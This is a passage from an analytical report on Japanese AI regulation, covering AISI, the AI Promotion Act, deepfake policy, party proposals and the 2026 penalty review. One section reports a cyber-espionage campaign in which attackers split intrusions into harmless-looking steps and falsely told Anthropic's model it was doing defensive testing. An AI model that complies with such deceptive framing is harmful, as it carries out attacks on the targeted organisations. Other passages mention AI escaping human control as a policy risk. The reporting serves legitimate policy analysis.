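The team proposed nothing specifically for loss of control. The nearest measures were the bill's safety tests and AISI's research. If the experts are right, reporting duties and fines look inadequate. A fine is of little use after a catastrophe, and the outline gave the state no explicit power to stop a training run or a release. A sceptic would reply that parliament should not write law for a danger nobody has yet observed. The team's compromise makes sense if the first dangerous systems give clear warning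 and the government can legislate quickly afterwards, but the team did not defend either assumption.

In September 2025 the internal affairs minister, Seiichiro Murakami, raised concerns about the military use of AI and loss of control over it at the first meeting of the government's AI headquarters, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. He wanted the government to bring in experts and study other countries' strategies thoroughly before it wrote its AI plan.

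### The AI Safety Institute

The Liberal Democratic Party headquarters' December 2023 recommendation also called for an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had announced theirs the month before, and the headquarters thought other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. It wanted an institute that spanned the ministries and included experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute would work with its British and American counterparts, draw up standards, research safety and train people in AI governance.

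Kishida announced the institute that same month, and it opened on 14 February 2024, exactly two months after the recommendation. The party team later wrote that the government had acted in line with its proposal. The timing is consistent with that, but the British and American announcements gave Kishida a reason to act even without the proposal. Ten ministries and agencies and five public bodies founded AISI, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, houses its secretariat.

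In April 2024 the Liberal Democratic Party team asked the government to "breathe life" into the new AISI by giving it staff and money. AISI was to be Japan's hub for evaluating AI safety. Among other tasks, it would develop test tools and red-teaming methods, prepare training materials, and consider how independent auditors might certify AI systems. It published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming later that year.

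Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) still had only about 30 staff in December 2025, when the Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to double that number, let AISI pay more than civil-service salaries, and have every ministry send it people. More ambitiously, the party wanted developers around the world to commission AISI to test their frontier models before release. Prime Minister Takaichi set a higher target of about 200 staff, roughly the size of the British institute, as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*.

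More staff would help, but AISI would still depend on developers' goodwill. A company that commissions a test can decide what to hand over and when, and can go elsewhere if it dislikes the results. Under the responsible AI bill, AISI might have received compulsory reports instead.

### Deepfakes and elections

In 2023 the Liberal Democratic Party team listed interference in democracy as a possible subject for legislation. A year later, its main proposal on elections was for voluntary action by companies. Twenty global companies had signed an accord in Munich in February 2024 to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections, and the team asked companies to do the same in Japan.

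The team was more willing to use law against the spread of false material. It wanted platforms to remove illegal content faster, including videos that impersonate people, and to be more open about how they handle such content. It asked the government to prepare broader measures against disinformation by that summer, possibly including legislation. It also proposed research on detecting AI-generated images and video, support for fact-checking, and media education for all ages.

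The team's request for "careful consideration" on elections is understandable, because a government that can order the removal of false political claims can also misuse that power. Removing impersonations faster raises fewer problems, since the victim can usually say that the video is fake. But the accord binds only companies that choose to join it, and someone trying to disrupt an election can use a freely downloadable model instead. Detection tools offer weak protection, because forgers can adjust their fakes until the tools miss them.

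### National security, cyberattacks and the hearing of Jack Clark

In the 2024 paper, the team treated security mainly as a reason to regulate the riskiest models and to recruit security experts for AISI. It also wanted research on attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems or introduce new ones. The paper has no policy on military AI.

By 2026 cyberattacks had become a much larger concern for the party. That May, in a party proposal for revising the national security strategy, its cybersecurity headquarters warned that attackers were using AI and that state-backed groups were breaking into critical infrastructure. Parliament had passed a law in 2025 to strengthen the country's cyber defences, and its main provisions took effect in October 2026. The party still wanted a response headquarters in the prime minister's office. In an interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai that November,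 Taira, who by then led the party's cybersecurity work, compared this to the headquarters that governments set up after earthquakes and typhoons.

Hirai's headquarters discussed the subject at its meeting with Anthropic's Jack Clark on 13 October 2026. Hirai said that AI had probably been used in recent attacks, and that people who routinely use AI and people who don't have different perceptions of it and of its danger. Clark then described methods of attack and how AI might develop. 春夏冬, whose report on the meeting drew on a party notice of 15 October, noted that the party did not disclose Clark's examples.

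In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking steps and told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that humans made decisions at only about four to six points in each operation.

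Members at the hearing asked for closer cooperation between Anthropic, the government's National Cybersecurity Office and AISI, which had already signed a cooperation agreement with the company in 2025. Such cooperation is useful because Anthropic knows a great deal about how people misuse its models. But Anthropic also sells AI in Japan, and Clark was in Tokyo for the first anniversary of its Japanese subsidiary, which DeveloperZine covered in *Anthropic Japan設立から1年、サイバーセキュリティとフィジカルAIにおける日本での取り組みを推進*. Officials who rely on a developer for information find it harder to judge whether it has told them enough, which was one of the arguments for compulsory reporting in 2024.

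In his reported remarks, Hirai discussed the threat but not what the law should require of developers. The party announced no proposals after the meeting. Nine days later, a new government council on AI and digital reform met for the first time, and its proposed topics included a review of the AI law, 春夏冬 reported.

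## Light regulation, the AI Promotion Act and its critics

### The case for light regulation

The government study group that prepared the AI Promotion Act made the case for light regulation in a draft interim report of 26 December 2024, published by the Cabinet Office. It accepted that laws with penalties are easier to enforce than guidelines. But such laws restrict people's rights, so lawmakers have to define precisely what they cover. That takes time, and AI changes quickly. Ministries can revise guidelines much faster.

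The group also thought that Japanese companies, which have a reputation for taking the law seriously, were unusually likely to overreact to a new AI law by avoiding research and services that it allowed. The group offered no evidence for this beyond the reputation.

Existing law applies to many of the harms people fear from AI. The group listed 14 risks and found relevant statutes for 12. For example, cloning a voice to trick someone out of money is fraud, and vehicle safety and product liability laws apply to the maker of a faulty self-driving car. The two risks without a relevant statute were people being harmed after becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI, and humans losing control of artificial general intelligence.

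The list overstates how complete the law is. Japan's criminal law on computer viruses applies to anyone who writes a virus with a chatbot's help, but it does not require the chatbot's developer to make the model refuse such requests.

The party headquarters under Hirai asked for legislation in December 2023, but in May 2024 it asked the government not to let rules discourage innovative businesses. Writing about digital policy in general, Hirai argued in the 2024 foreword that Japan could learn from other countries' mistakes. That argument would support letting the European Union regulate AI first, though he was not writing about the EU's AI Act.

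### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's main soft law on AI is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries issued in April 2024. The guidelines distinguish between developers, who train models and build AI systems; providers, who put them into products and services; and business users. If a hospital buys a note-taking service that runs on an American model, the American company is the developer, the seller of the service is the provider and the hospital is the user. Each is supposed to tell the next what it needs to know about the risks.

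All three should follow ten common principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. These are almost the same as the seven principles Hirai presented to ministers in 2019, except that safety is new and fairness, accountability and transparency are now separate items.

The ministries issued an updated version after seven months. They plan another for March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The planned version would cover AI agents and robots, with measures such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when it behaves abnormally.

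This flexibility makes the process less open than legislation, since a bill would have to go through parliament in public. A separate expert group has been revising the guidelines' list of AI risks since August 2026, and officials did not publish their working papers for any of its first three meetings, as 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reported.

### How the binding duties disappeared

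In early 2024 both the party and the government were considering legal duties for the most powerful models. The party's AI team endorsed the direction of the responsible AI bill in April. On 22 May the Cabinet Office presented its own paper on AI legislation to the government's AI Strategy Council, with Sanae Takaichi attending as science and technology minister. The council's members supported the paper. One described the approach as using soft law as much as possible while considering necessary legal rules for high-risk AI, according to the minutes (AI戦略会議, 2024). The same member thought much of the disagreement arose because people had not settled what "high risk" meant or which rules would suit it.

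The study group began work in August. It heard from 15 researchers, companies and other organisations, including Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Meta. No trade union or consumer group gave evidence, although one member of the study group came from an association of consumer advisers.

By December the group wanted legal restrictions only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. It was worried about over-cautious companies, and it also had no reliable way to decide which models to regulate, since size is a poor guide to what a model can do. Other countries used training computation or the number of users, and the group did not find a better test. It left weapons and cyberattacks to the ministries responsible for security. It postponed binding duties rather than rejecting them for good, saying that the government should reconsider if new risks appeared that existing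 law could not handle.

President Trump revoked the American executive order the month after the draft, so the revocation cannot explain the draft, although the group already knew he had won the election.

The evidence for the party's role in this is indirect. In its 2024 white paper, the party asked for the "minimum necessary" law, which could easily cover a law without penalties. The study group almost certainly knew of the alternative, since two of its members were drafters of the responsible AI bill. The LDP also vetted the government's bill and must have accepted it. The party therefore shares responsibility for the result, but this does not show that it asked for the duties to be removed.

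### What the Act does

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act created an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The headquarters prepares the AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI research, use and safety, and can ask other public bodies to cooperate.

The government completed the first plan in December 2025 and had a revised draft about six months later. Officials were concerned about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The government can evidently revise the plan fast enough to keep up with the technology, which it can't do with a statute, but the plan binds the government and not companies.

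Two articles deal with companies, as 春夏冬 explained, and neither carries a penalty. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government policy. Article 16 requires the state to collect information, analyse cases in which improper use or development of AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds.

Suppose a chatbot persuades many users to hand over private data. Officials could look into the case, ask the company how it happened, advise it to change the system and warn the public. If the company refused to answer, officials would have to find some other law it had broken. The study group had expected the duty to cooperate to work anyway, because it thought writing a duty into law has some effect on companies.

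| | Responsible AI bill (2024 outline) | AI Promotion Act (2025) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of large foundation models, designated by the state | Businesses that use AI, in general terms | Developers, sellers and users, depending on the risk |
| Test for powerful models | Undecided | None | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Main duties | Seven, including safety tests and protecting model weights | Cooperate with government policy | For the most powerful models: evaluate them, report incidents, document them |
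| Reports to the state | Regular and compulsory | On request, with no penalty for refusing | Compulsory |
| Banned uses | None | None | Several |
| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Supporters of light regulation can fairly cite this as an example of the problems with writing detailed rules before the technical standards are ready. But the proposal left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which are the closest to what the Japanese drafters wanted in 2024.

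### Does voluntary cooperation bind foreign developers?

Most generative AI used in Japan comes from foreign companies. The study group wanted the law to cover these companies, partly because exempting them would put Japanese companies at a disadvantage. It suggested that officials approach them through their Japanese branches.

In November 2026 officials acknowledged that some companies had refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞, the news site that 春夏冬 edits. The officials did not name the companies or the inquiry, so it is unclear whether any of the companies were foreign. The refusals are still the best evidence so far against relying on cooperation, because the Act was new and the government was asking only for information.

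Lawyers and other experts on a government working group raised further problems with the Act on 28 October 2026. The published minutes do not identify the speakers. One said that Article 16 worked in some areas and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another said that the article is written for infringements that have already happened, so it is unclear whether officials can demand a report when harm is only likely. A third said that industry-specific laws apply near the point of use, which leaves model development and experiments without any rules.

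The usual reply is that binding rules are also hard to enforce abroad. Members of the group worried that an unenforceable law would burden only Japanese companies, and the Japanese developer SB Intuitions raised the same concern in a hearing on 11 November. This is a better argument for designing penalties carefully than for having none, since Japan can put pressure on foreign companies with customers in Japan.

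Foreign developers disagree with each other about regulation. At the same hearing, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported incident reports and six-monthly risk reports from developers of the most advanced models. It also asked that countries accept each other's evaluations. Google advised against a rigid approach and any duties before release, and wanted reporting limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic may gain if competitors have to do what it already does, and Google may save money if nobody has to.

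Some people might think that even the 2025 Act goes too far. The duty to "cooperate with policy" is vague, and officials may take "other necessary measures" after an inquiry. A cautious company could treat informal advice as an order, which would give officials power without the procedures that normally limit it. The study group saw this danger and said officials must respect due process and not use their powers arbitrarily. A clear legal duty with a right of appeal could be easier on companies in this respect than a vague duty to cooperate.

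### Do weak trust or heavy rules hold back adoption?

The government justified the Act with survey figures showing that 9% of people in Japan personally used generative AI, 13% had confidence in current rules and 77% supported regulation. In its summary of the bill, the Cabinet Office also compared private investment in AI in 2023, which was about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States.

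According to the study group, Japan's 77% was about in the middle of the 17 countries surveyed, though officials compared it with lower figures for the United States, Germany and China. Japan did rank last in confidence in current rules.

Japan had no AI-specific law at the time, so heavy rules can't have caused the 9%, and removing AI rules couldn't have fixed it. Defenders of light regulation can still argue that new rules would make matters worse.

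The trust explanation has somewhat more support. Another survey asked 620 people who were undecided about generative AI, or did not want to use it, what would change their minds. Among the most popular answers were a proper system for monitoring and auditing its use and rules on privacy and leaks, each chosen by about 22%. Respondents could choose several answers, but even if nobody chose both of these, most people chose neither. Better rules might persuade a minority of this group to use generative AI.

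A larger survey from July 2025 suggests that the type of work matters a lot. It asked 96,156 workers whether their employer had introduced generative AI, including trials and optional use. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) gives the results, some of which are below:

| Industry | Share of workers reporting use |
|---|---:|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
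| Finance | 38.5% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Medicine and care | 8.9% |

All these industries were under the same AI law. Finance and medicine both have strict rules of their own, yet finance is near the top in adoption and medicine is last. Chatbots are more useful to people who work at a desk. These differences suggest that neither side should expect the AI Promotion Act, or its amendment, to change adoption very much. Trust may still matter, since a hospital has more to fear from a wrong answer than a marketing department does.

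The figures are also not comparable with the earlier 9%, which measured personal use. The survey took place before the Act was fully in force, so it cannot be used to judge whether the Act has helped.

### The Communist Party's request for a halt

On 1 October 2026 the Japanese Communist Party's members of parliament asked the government to press the United States, China and other countries to suspend or ban the development of the most advanced AI. They also wanted Japan to propose talks, through the United Nations and elsewhere, on an international agreement that would provide for monitoring and human control of AI.

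The party mainly argued that AI could escape human control and attack infrastructure or the financial system, and that military AI could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. It pointed out that systems had already carried out unexpected cyberattacks, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of the danger and calling for stronger regulation. It also argued that Japan could not protect itself with domestic law alone, since the danger crosses borders.

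At home, the party wanted the government to stop prioritizing promotion and competitiveness. It called for supervision of AI companies and their large customers and investors, protection against AI-related job cuts, an end to military uses, and an assessment body independent of both government and industry. AISI would not meet the independence requirement because ministries and public bodies founded it.

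Tetsuro Fukunaga, the Cabinet Office official who received the request, agreed that the risk from advanced AI had grown since the Basic Plan of July, according to Akahata, the party's newspaper. He said that a review of the AI Promotion Act was also under consideration. This was a notable concession less than three months after the plan, but not a commitment to seek a halt. On the same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told a government meeting that using high-performance AI was essential to Japan's growth strategy.

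The request is strong on the danger that the 2025 Act handles worst, for which the study group had found no relevant law. But Japan has little power over American and Chinese developers, and the party did not explain how inspectors would detect secret training. The party could answer that someone has to propose an agreement first, and that Japan managed to start the Hiroshima AI Process. However, the G7 agreed there on voluntary guidance among allies, which is far easier than getting rivals to stop.

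### The 2026 review

On 22 October 2026 the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws and to strengthen AISI, according to the prime minister's office. The Act's review clause already required the government to consider changes. According to 春夏冬, a discussion paper for the meeting mentioned AI that keeps improving itself, and Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo called for a legal basis for reports from developers, so that the state could assess such a development quickly.

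Several people who had worked on the party's papers then took part in revising the law. Shishido chaired the seven-member working group, and three of its other members, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, had helped draft the responsible AI bill in 2024. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office and former executive director of the party's AI team, opened the first meeting by saying that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was no longer adequate.

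By 18 November the group already had an outline that included duties to take safety measures and report serious harm, powers to demand information and issue orders, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. The outline kept the general policy of promoting AI and rejected a single law for all AI risks. The new duties would apply only to highly capable AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosives terrorism, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. They would also cover foreign services with enough users in Japan. Companies that merely build someone else's model into their products would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider.

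On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a bill. According to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. Kyodo News reported that companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods and biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own.

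If a company failed to take adequate measures, the government would first issue a recommendation, then an order if the company ignored it, and a penalty only if the company disobeyed the order. The working group called this an "indirect" penalty. It is fair to companies, since there is no settled standard yet for adequate safety and they would know what the government wanted before it punished them. But a company could neglect its safety duty, cause a disaster and face no penalty under this law for the neglect itself. The group had discussed emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake, but its outline ruled out direct penalties.

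The size of the penalties is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and up to a year in prison for individuals, but the Jiji and Kyodo reports give no amounts. If that figure is right, the fine would matter little to a large developer. The EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million. The risk of prison, or of bad publicity in an important market, might matter more.

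The proposal is narrower than the responsible AI bill, which would also have required regular reports and outside testing. Like that bill, it would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, and the working group noted that officials may not know who developed them. The group had not yet decided how capable a model must be to fall under the law. The first meeting's papers compared the EU's threshold with the one in California and other American states, which is ten times higher at 10²⁶ operations. One member argued that the government should also measure what models can do, because the computation needed for a given capability will fall.

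The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other provisions to make AI easier to use, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*.
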